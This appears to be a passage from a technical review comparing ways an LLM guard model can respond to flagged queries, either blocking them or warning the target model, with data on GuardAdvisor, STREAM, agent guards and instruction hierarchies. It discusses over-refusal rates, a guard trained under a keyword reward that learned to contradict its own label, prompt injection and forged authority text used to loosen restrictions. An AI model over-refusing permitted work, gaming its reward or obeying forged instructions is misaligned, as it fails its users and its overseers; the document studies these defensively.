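An explained refusal is more transparent, but the user still gets no answer. If the guard advises instead, the target model always answers. In practice, the software adds advice only if the guard flags a concern, so a plainly harmless query goes through unchanged. The paper's formula puts the advice before the query, but the prompt template in its appendix puts it after.

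Huang and colleagues object to blocking mainly because the guard and the target may follow different rules. An operator might allow a writing assistant to produce romantic fiction, while the guard's developers tuned it to flag anything sexual. Blocking lets the guard's rules override the operator's, whereas a warning lets the target keep following the operator's rules and use the guard's output as one more piece of information.

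Huang and colleagues limited the guard to two verdicts partly because one request can involve several risks and harmless requests can also go wrong. A user may ask for live weather in Paris from a model that can't access it, and the model may make up a forecast. Another user may put a space after every letter, as in "O B J E C T S", which can confuse the model. A list of crimes doesn't cover such cases, so the guard marks the query as harmless and describes the problem in the explanation. Huang and colleagues call these concerns honesty and robustness.

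### How the advisor learned to raise fewer alarms

The researchers trained the guard, called GuardAdvisor, on about 200,000 queries drawn from more than 55 public datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an explanation of 30 to 100 words for each query, and GPT-4o-mini discarded those that didn't fit their labels. Two people then checked a sample of 128 and, in total, disagreed with a label or explanation once.

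Training started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the labels and explanations. It was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several outputs for each query, a judge model scored each output 1 or 0, and training favoured the outputs that scored above the average for that query. An earlier reward that only matched keywords failed because the model learned to contradict itself. Given a request for bars that skip age checks, it wrote "This is a harmless user input" and then explained why the request was harmful. The final judge therefore also checks that the explanation agrees with the label.

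The second stage greatly reduced false alarms, but the guard also missed more harmful queries. After imitation alone, it classified 69 per cent of harmless queries and 98 per cent of harmful ones correctly. Practice on new harmless datasets and a better balance of categories changed these figures to 95 and 86 per cent. Losing 12 points of detection to avoid false alarms is odd in a system meant to make false alarms less harmful. If the target can safely ignore bad advice, the earlier, more suspicious guard should have been the better advisor.

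The table compares the finished guard with others on 5,711 harmless and 3,063 harmful test queries.

| Guard model | Correct on harmless queries | Correct on harmful queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | 80.1% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

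GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GuardAdvisor also had to write an explanation consistent with the label, so their scores may slightly understate how well they detect harm. Even so, GuardAdvisor detects harm no better than Granite Guardian on average, so any advantage it has must come from how the target model uses its advice.

### What the advice did to the answers

Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini. They generated two answers to each query, one with advice and one without, and a language model judged which was better. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won; the rest were ties.

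| Source of the advice | Robustness: with advice | Robustness: without | Honesty: with advice | Honesty: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 44.1% |

GuardAdvisor's advice clearly helped, but GPT-4o's advice made answers to noisy queries worse. The percentages for robustness are consistent with 347 comparisons. If that is the number, answers given with GPT-4o's advice lost 205 and won 137, a difference too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4o was about as accurate as GuardAdvisor at distinguishing harmful from harmless queries, so accurate detection does not guarantee useful advice. A comment on a harmless query can also make the target's answer worse without causing a refusal.

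Part of GuardAdvisor's lead may come from training on queries similar to the test queries. All of its honesty test queries came from HoneSet, which also supplied most of its honesty training examples, though the researchers kept the two sets of queries separate. The judge's instructions may also have favored GuardAdvisor, because they ranked an honest admission of the model's limits above solving the user's problem, and advice such as "the model cannot access live data" prompts that admission.

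All of these queries were harmless. The experiment tested whether advice helps a model cope with typing noise and admit what it can't do. Huang and colleagues don't report how often a warned target gave harmful answers or refused legitimate requests. Their claim that advising maintains safety while "substantially reducing over-refusal" rests on two worked cases, a request for romantic fiction and a factual question about reproductive health. The target answered both within its operator's rules, but two chosen examples can't show how often it would do so.

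### The formal argument for safety

In place of a measured rate of harmful output, the appendix offers a proof. It defines `β` as the highest probability that the target gives an unsafe answer after the guard has advised it that a query is harmful. Then:

`risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + β · P(guard flags the query)`

This is the comparison from the start of this section, with `β` in place of `s1`. It gives a limit on how much less safe advising can be than blocking, but the limit is only useful if `β` is small. Huang and colleagues expect `β` to be very small but don't measure it. Based on the STREAM results for category warnings from Llama Guard 3 on GPT-4.1, the average success rate despite a warning could be anywhere up to 77 per cent.

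One of the appendix's two reasons to expect a low `β` is a general theorem that extra information cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it optimally. A label with an explanation should therefore be at least as good as a label alone. But language models don't use information optimally, as shown by GPT-4o's advice, which lost more often than it won.

The other reason is that a specific explanation should make the opening words of a refusal much more likely than any alternative. If the model's raw score for the first word of a refusal exceeds the score of every other candidate by at least `κ`, and the vocabulary has `V` tokens, the chance of a different first word is at most:

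`(V − 1) · e^(−κ)`

With 100,000 tokens, this limit stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until `κ` reaches about 11.5. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent requires a `κ` of about 16, which makes the refusal word roughly ten million times as likely as any single alternative. The true chance could be far below the limit, but we would have to measure it to find out. A model that opens with a refusal can still give an unsafe answer, because it can apologise and then comply.

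The operator can also force the target to begin its response with a refusal whenever the guard flags a query. The proof then gives `β = 0` and exactly the same safety as blocking. But the target would also refuse every harmless query that the guard flags by mistake, so advising would lose its only advantage over blocking.

A fairly small test would be enough to measure `β`. By the paper's formula, testing 1,000 harmful queries that the guard had flagged would give the average rate of unsafe answers to within about 4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

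### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, 1 per cent of them harmful. A guard with Llama Guard 3's error rates from the table flags 96 of the 100 harmful conversations and 4,257 (43 per cent) of the 9,900 harmless ones. A guard with GuardAdvisor's rates flags 86 harmful conversations and about 495 harmless ones. The next table shows how many legitimate requests the chatbot would refuse because of those flags. The refusal rates under warning are assumptions.

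| What happens after a flag | 43% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks the request | 4,257 | 495 |
| The target refuses half of the harmless requests with a warning | 2,129 | 248 |
| The target refuses a fifth of them | 851 | 99 |
| The target refuses a twentieth of them | 213 | 25 |

No experiment described so far measured this refusal rate for category warnings on ordinary conversations, and the closest evidence is mixed. GPT-4 still answered nearly all the exam questions that Bergeron wrongly flagged. But the official Llama 2 safety prompt led Llama 2 to refuse 21 per cent of harmless questions, and two Llama 3.2 models often refused when SafeMT's moderator gave them safety rules.

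Warning also allows some harmful answers that blocking would have prevented. This comparison assumes that the target complies with every harmful request when there is no warning or block, and with half of those that carry a warning. With the first guard, blocking lets through only the 4 harmful conversations that the guard missed, while warning lets through 52. If the target refuses a fifth of the wrongly flagged requests, warning results in answers to 3,406 legitimate requests that blocking would have stopped, or about 71 for each of the 48 additional harmful answers.

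Whether that is a good exchange depends on the harm. For requests to insult a colleague, an operator might accept it. For requests about nerve agents, no operator should. If `r` is the share of wrongly flagged requests that the target refuses, and one harmful answer is as bad as `H` refused legitimate requests, then blocking is better when:

`H > (1 − r) / s1 × (harmless flags / harmful flags)`

For the first guard this gives 0.8 / 0.5 × 4,257 / 96, which is 71 again, and for the second it gives about 9. The case for warning over blocking is therefore strongest when the guard is bad, and it weakens as the developer improves the guard.

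The 43 per cent comes from a test set and isn't a reliable forecast for real traffic. About 70 per cent of the harmless queries came from ToxicChat and the WildGuard test set, which are used to test how well systems detect harmful content. Such collections tend to contain more borderline queries than everyday use does. Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate varies between tests as much as its detection rate does. It flagged 0.2 per cent of the harmless conversations in the test by Shen and colleagues. At that rate, blocking would reject only 20 legitimate requests in the example, so warning instead could help very little.

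Zhao and colleagues tested the guard on harmless prompts that a target model had wrongly refused. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of those that Llama 2 had refused, and half of those that Llama 3 had refused. Blocking these prompts does no extra harm, because the target would have refused them anyway. A warning is unlikely to help, since it gives an overcautious model another reason to refuse. The table therefore exaggerates the advantage of warning to the extent that the guard and target make the same mistakes.

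Zhao and colleagues also built a guard that uses the representation of harm in the target's hidden states, described earlier. It correctly classified 78.5 per cent of the prompts that Llama 3 had wrongly refused, compared with 50 per cent for Llama Guard 3. It also detected 65 per cent of the successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 7 per cent for Llama Guard 3. A guard like this could reduce both false alarms and missed jailbreaks, whether the system responds to a flag by warning the model or blocking the request, but it needs access to the target's hidden states.

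### Warning more often than one could block

So far the comparison has held the flags fixed, but an operator who warns doesn't have to use the threshold of an operator who blocks. If false alarms are cheaper, the guard can be more suspicious and catch attacks that a cautious blocker would miss. Warnings then prevent more attacks if:

`d(warning) · (1 − s1/s0) > d(blocking)`

In the test by Shen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged 21 per cent of the attacks and 14 per cent of the harmless conversations, while GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages, flagged 59 and 35 per cent. Warning on GPT-5.2's flags would prevent more attacks than blocking on Qwen3Guard's if the warnings stopped at least 36 per cent of the attacks they accompanied. It would also lead to fewer refusals of legitimate requests if the target model refused less than 39 per cent of those wrongly flagged. The trained STREAM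 moderator's warnings stopped at least half of the flagged attacks on GPT-4.1 on average, assuming flagged and unflagged attacks were equally likely to succeed without a warning, so stopping 36 per cent looks achievable.

TurnGate flagged 82 per cent of the same attacks and only 17 per cent of the harmless conversations, so blocking on its flags would stop more attacks than blocking or warning on GPT-5.2's flags, even if every warning worked. TurnGate also suits blocking because it relies on the draft answer. Software can simply discard a finished draft, whereas a warning at that stage requires the target to write the answer again.

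Operators can also block when the guard is nearly certain or the possible harm is severe, and warn when the case is doubtful. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that also grades its responses. When a request matches the system's detection rules, a language model chooses between allowing it, a soft refusal for lower risks and a hard refusal for cases such as instructions for abuse. A hard refusal must begin with a fixed apology, stay under 80 words and avoid repeating the request. Because the soft option is still a refusal, a harmless request flagged by mistake gets an answer only if this model allows it. Replacing the soft refusal with a warning would let the target model decide whether to answer.

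### The cost in accuracy

The STREAM experiment includes no harmless conversations, but its MMLU and GSM8K results give some idea of how much warnings reduce the model's ordinary ability. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, then GSM8K.

| Moderator | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 / 93.3 | 92.1 / 94.9 | 61.9 / 80.7 |
| Granite Guardian | 91.1 / 93.3 | 92.0 / 94.9 | 60.0 / 80.4 |
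| Llama Guard 3 | 91.1 / 92.5 | 92.1 / 94.8 | 59.5 / 80.7 |
| Omni-Moderation | 91.1 / 93.1 | 91.4 / 94.5 | 59.5 / 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.2 / 92.9 | 91.8 / 94.5 | 60.4 / 81.5 |
| DeepSeek, untrained | 90.4 / 92.8 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 52.5 / 80.2 |
| DeepSeek, trained | 87.2 / 92.4 | 88.9 / 94.5 | 57.5 / 83.3 |

Warnings from the three dedicated guard models made almost no difference to the OpenAI models, but warnings from the trained moderator lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.1 points on GPT-4.1, 3.2 on o4-mini and 4.4 on Nemotron. All three drops exceed their margins of error, and GPT-4.1's wrong answers rose from about 99 to 146. This is a substantial loss for a chatbot that people use mainly for factual questions, although Kuo and colleagues call the effect on the OpenAI models' abilities negligible.

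Blocking the flagged questions could not have scored higher on these tests. A refused question counts as wrong, so blocking loses every correct answer the target would have given to a flagged question, while a warning loses only some. If the trained moderator flagged a fifth of the MMLU questions, blocking would have lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 18 points.

But exam questions are a poor test of over-refusal. They rarely resemble harmful requests, and a model that has to choose between four options may pick one even when a warning has made it more cautious. The requests most at risk of being wrongly refused are sensitive but legitimate, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a novelist's about forged documents. Kuo and colleagues did not test a set of such questions. Their moderator has instructions to warn whenever in doubt, so it would warn most often about these requests,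 and the target would have the most reason to take those warnings seriously.

### The cost in time

Every guard model takes time to read the conversation. Huang and colleagues report that GuardAdvisor needs less than 5 per cent of the target's own running time and that the whole system adds between 2 and 10 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target are typical:

| Share of harmful queries | Average time without advice | With advice | Increase |
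|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 841.7 ms | 864.2 ms | 2.7% |
| 1% | 838.1 ms | 864.6 ms | 3.2% |
| 5% | 822.2 ms | 866.4 ms | 5.4% |
| 10% | 802.2 ms | 868.6 ms | 8.3% |

The increase grows with the share of harmful queries because the target runs twice on each one, first on the original query and then with the advice. The published times almost exactly match 22 milliseconds for the guard on every query plus about 440 milliseconds for the second run on each harmful one. They therefore include no time for false alarms, which would also trigger a second run. Harmless queries take about 840 milliseconds, so if 1 per cent of queries were harmful and the guard wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, the increase would be about 8 per cent instead of 3 per cent. With an equally fast guard that wrongly flagged 43 per cent, it would be about 46 per cent.

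A system can avoid the second run by waiting for the guard's verdict before it starts the target. The user then waits an extra 22 milliseconds, or about 3 per cent longer. Huang and colleagues suggest starting both models at once and interrupting the target if the guard flags the query, which removes the delay for unflagged queries. STREAM's moderator writes up to 500 tokens of reasoning and warning before the target can begin. It would probably be slower than a guard that returns one word, but Kuo and colleagues don't report its running time. Blocking is faster than any of these designs on flagged queries, because a fixed refusal takes no time to generate.

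### Evidence from agents

Researchers have compared the two approaches more directly in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. In a common attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. If a guard model aborts the task when it detects these instructions, the user loses legitimate work because of something the attacker wrote.

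Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, gave the agent feedback instead. Their guard checks each tool call before the agent makes it and gives feedback on whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack and how safe the call is. The agent can then choose another action. This cut harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10 per cent under prompt injection. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a similar guard, which chooses between "proceed", "refuse" and "update", where "update" directs the agent to drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the rest.

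These gains don't transfer directly to multi-turn attacks on a chatbot. Feedback can help after a correctly flagged prompt injection because the user still has a legitimate task for the model to complete. In a multi-turn attack, the user is the attacker, so there is usually no such task.

Intervention can still make responses less useful when it changes what the model writes. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents completed between 70.2 and 71.3 per cent of their tasks whether or not a guard checked their tool calls, and the share of unsafe calls fell from 10.6 to 7.1 per cent with the guard. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a server corrected the content of responses, which reduced their usefulness by 22.3 per cent.

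Wrong advice did much more harm in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). The paper tested two agents, one running on GLM-5.3-Flash and the other on Gemini-3.7-Flash, with deliberately damaged feedback from a guard. Empty, irrelevant or corrupted feedback lowered task completion for both. Its effect on safety was inconsistent, as the GLM agent followed safety rules more often and the Gemini agent less often. In a condition called "Full Inversion", which presumably reversed the guard's verdicts, the GLM agent completed 20 per cent of its tasks and the Gemini agent 5 per cent. The Gemini agent broke no safety rules in that condition, but the result for its user was close to having every task blocked.

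## Where should the warning go, and do deployed assistants use one?

At least one developer, Anthropic, says it uses such warnings. Its classifiers can add text to the input of its chatbot Claude when a conversation looks risky. It isn't clear where a warning works best, because the main experiments on warnings each tried only one placement.

STREAM puts its warning after the user's latest message. The formula in Guardian-as-an-Advisor puts the advice before the query. In *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the moderator writes safety rules and its guess at the user's intent into the system prompt, at the start of the input.

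The three designs differ in how close the warning is to the answer and in whose text it appears to be.

| Placement | Position | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user's latest message (Guardian-as-an-Advisor) | Near the end of the input, unless the message is long | The user |
| After the user's latest message (STREAM) | Directly before the answer | The user |
| System prompt (SafeMT) | Before the whole conversation | The operator |

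There is little evidence on where to put the warning, and it is mixed. SafeMT suggests that models may lose track of their safety rules as a dialogue grows, which would favour a warning near the end. But in the self-reminder experiment, the half of the reminder before the query worked better than the half after it.

### How much priority does system text get?

The case for putting the warning in the system prompt depends on the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text in a model's input. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchy, which sets the instruction a model should follow when two sources conflict, from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction. Suppose an operator's system prompt forbids writing documents in a doctor's name, and a user asks for a sick note signed by Dr Hale. A model that respects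 the hierarchy declines, even if the user says the rule no longer applies.

Developers fine-tune models to follow the hierarchy. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples of conflicting instructions, where the model had to follow the higher-priority one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews later benchmarks on which models often failed to do this. On SysBench, even basic control through system messages was unreliable in realistic multi-turn conversations. IHEval ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Models did much worse when these sources conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little.

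A third benchmark, Control Illusion, found that models respond more to claims of social authority than to the intended hierarchy. Naming a credible author in the warning might therefore matter as much as where the warning is placed.

In OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026), further training on a dataset of such conflicts raised GPT-5-Mini's robustness from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, cutting failures by nearly two thirds. Models trained this way may give more weight to a warning in the system prompt than the target models in the SafeMT experiment did.

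Language models that judge answers have the same weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when system and user prompts conflict, judges often prefer the answer that follows the user. On examples from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, even though those conversations had at most two turns and three constraints. A developer who trains a target model on such a judge's preferences could teach that model to put the user's request above the operator's rules.

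An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, so even a perfect one would do little for a warning that only names a category, which isn't an instruction. SafeMT's rules are instructions, so putting them in the system prompt would help them more. An operator could give a category name a similar effect by adding a standing rule, such as one telling the model to reread the earlier messages before answering whenever a warning appears.

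### Who wrote the warning?

Chat software labels each part of the input as system, user or assistant text. If a moderator adds a line to the user's message, the line carries the user's label. STREAM's template does not correct this. Huang and colleagues' advisor template introduces the advice with "The guard model gives suggestions for this query". This identifies the guard model as the source, but a user could type the same sentence.

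The target may therefore mistake the warning for the user's own words. Writers often put content warnings on their stories, so "#Warning: Violence" under a request for a short story could look like a description of what the user wants. The target may also mention the warning in its reply. A user with an innocent question wouldn't know why the chatbot was talking about crimes, and an attacker would learn that a guard model had flagged the conversation. Kuo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the defence, and a target that mentions its warnings undermines that assumption.

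The target also can't tell a real warning from a forged one if both arrive as user text. *IH-Challenge* includes an attack that uses fake high-priority system instructions to try to extract a PIN protected by the real system message.

Forgery matters less for warnings than for permissions, though. A forged warning mostly makes the target more cautious, which doesn't help an attacker. The risk comes from text that claims to lift a restriction. Anthropic's rule for Claude uses this difference. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, April 2026) states that Anthropic never sends reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions. It also notes that users can add tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic, and tells Claude to treat such text with caution if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values.

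With this rule, the target doesn't have to identify who wrote a piece of text. It can consider any text that calls for more care and distrust any text that calls for less. But a fake warning in a document the user pastes in could make the target refuse a legitimate request. The guard model also can't credibly retract a false alarm in the user's message, so the software has to delete the old warning instead.

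### A system message beside the answer

A developer can place a warning close to the answer and still give it the operator's authority. On 28 May 2026, together with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) launched system messages that a developer can insert directly after a user's turn. In the sick-note example, the request for a note signed by Dr Hale would stay as the user wrote it, and the warning would follow in a separate system message.

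Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that Claude treats a system message sent mid-conversation as coming from the operator and prioritizes it over the user's text when the two conflict. The page recommends these messages for facts that the application observes during a conversation, which would include a guard model's flag.

Putting the warning at the end of the conversation also saves computation. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it on the next turn, but only if that beginning stays identical. Adding a warning to the system prompt on the tenth turn changes the start of the input, so the model has to process the whole conversation again. If the warning comes at the end, the model only has to process the new text.

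Old warnings need not accumulate either. A beta feature lets developers limit a system message to the current turn. Once the next user message arrives, the system message stays in the stored conversation, but the model no longer receives it. The target's earlier refusal remains in its input and may still have some effect. Zhu and colleagues edited refusals out of the SafeMT dialogues partly because these could remind a model of its safety rules, but they did not measure how strong this effect was.

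Anthropic advises developers to phrase system messages as context rather than as commands that override the user. Claude's training makes it resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in the system role, so telling it to ignore the user is less effective than telling it what has changed. A category warning already has this form because it contains only a classification.

Anthropic warns against copying outside text into system messages, because the model would treat that text as the operator's instructions. If a moderator writes its own warning as a system message, it might quote the user and create this problem. A warning that only names a category from a fixed list avoids it.

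The label also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the warning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that directly follows a tool result, because their training makes them distrust instructions in that position. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to keep their own instructions out of tool results, where Claude may ignore them or flag them as an attack. These limits affect agents more than ordinary chatbots.

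### How to compare placements

STREAM's and SafeMT's warnings differ in both position and apparent author, so the two effects could cancel out in a comparison. The invented figures below show the share of flagged attacks that get a harmful answer when the same warning appears in each of four places.

| Label on the warning | Start of the conversation | After the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| User | 60% | 50% |
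| System | 50% | 40% |

STREAM's placement (user text at the end) and SafeMT's (system text at the start) both give 50 per cent. An experiment with only these two would find no difference, even though the system label and the later position each prevent 10 points of harmful answers. With all four, researchers can separate the effects:

`effect of the system label = ½ · [(user, start − system, start) + (user, end − system, end)]`

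`effect of the later position = ½ · [(user, start − user, end) + (system, start − system, end)]`

With 300 flagged turns in each of the four conditions, each effect would have a margin of error of about 6 points if the answers were independent. Comparing only two conditions would give a margin of about 8 points. Placing the warning just before the latest message, as Huang and colleagues did, would be a fifth condition.

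The warning's wording, including any phrase that names its author, would have to be the same wherever the warning appears. Researchers could then repeat the test with and without such a phrase to see whether naming the author can make up for the wrong label. They would also need dialogues of different lengths, a target model that accepts system messages late in a conversation and, as in the test of wording, harmless conversations the guard had flagged by mistake.

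The judge should score how harmful each answer is, without seeing the warning. If it judged which answer followed the instructions better, the bias reported in *IF-RewardBench* could lead it to favour answers that obeyed the user. Researchers should also count how often an answer mentions the warning or attributes it to the user, because a harm score would not record either mistake.

### What Anthropic says about its own practice

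Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls its version of this warning "response steering". Several classifiers, themselves Claude models, run alongside the conversation, each looking for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic can also stop Claude from responding, but only in "a narrow set of cases". Blocking may have become more common since August 2025, as Claude Haiku 5.5 comes with safety classifiers that can decline a request outright.

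The system prompt for Opus 4.7 describes a similar mechanism. It lists six reminders that Claude might receive if the user's message triggers a classifier or some other condition is met, including "cyber_warning", "ip_reminder" and "ethics_reminder". Some of these sound like category warnings, but the prompt doesn't include their text, so they may contain detailed instructions.

The prompt gives the position of only one of the six, the "long_conversation_reminder", which Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal, so a reminder that appears at the wrong moment need not make the answer worse. Anthropic has therefore described adding text in the same two places as SafeMT and STREAM.

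The published prompts don't give a full picture of current practice, so Anthropic may still be using a reminder that is missing from them. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for these documents, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it still described the rules and attributed them to blocks of text outside the published prompt. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

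Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's coding agent receives a warning when a tool result looks like planted instructions.

Anthropic's advice to other developers is closer to blocking. It suggests screening each user's input with a small model first, and in its example of a financial assistant, a request that fails the check gets a fixed refusal. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also offers developers free filters that detect potentially harmful prompts and manage "real-time actions", without specifying whether those actions include warning the model. OpenAI leaves the handling of flagged content to the developer's application.

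None of these Anthropic documents reports how much the added text changes Claude's answers. The company could measure this by withholding the text from a random share of flagged test conversations and comparing the answers.

### Mistral's fixed safety prompt

The French developer Mistral offered a simpler alternative that needs no guard model. Its *Safe Prompt* describes a setting that puts the same short system prompt before every conversation, harmful or not. The prompt begins with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and includes an instruction to avoid harmful or prejudiced content in replies.

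Mistral reports that with this prompt, its models declined every question in an adversarial set from its community. It doesn't give the size of the set or the result without the prompt, so the models might have declined most of the questions anyway. Mistral also shows two of the models, with the prompt on, correctly explaining how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Mistral has since deprecated the setting and recommends its Custom Guardrails, which let developers choose moderation categories and thresholds.

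A fixed prompt may do little to improve the target's own judgement. The finding in the title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) is that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, measures the two separately. If `H` is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and `F` the share of harmless ones, then:

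`discriminability = z(H) − z(F)`

`bias towards answering = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]`

The function `z` converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The earlier experiment with the official Llama 2 safety prompt is a rough example. Averaged over eight models, `H` rose from 63 to 95 per cent and `F` from 1 to 8 per cent. Discriminability rose by only about 0.4, from 2.7 to 3.1, while the bias towards answering fell by 1.1, from 1.0 to −0.1. The prompt therefore mostly made the models more ready to refuse, which is consistent with the earlier evidence from their hidden states.

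A guard model can limit that change to the conversations it flags. Suppose an operator adds the same safety prompt only after a flag, and the guard flags 86 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, about the rates GuardAdvisor achieved. If the prompt affects flagged requests the same way as the rest, the target would refuse about 1.4 per cent of harmless requests instead of 8 per cent. It would comply with about 9.5 per cent of harmful ones instead of 5 per cent, because the guard misses some. The drop in refusals of harmless requests would be smaller if the guard and the target tend to make the same mistakes.
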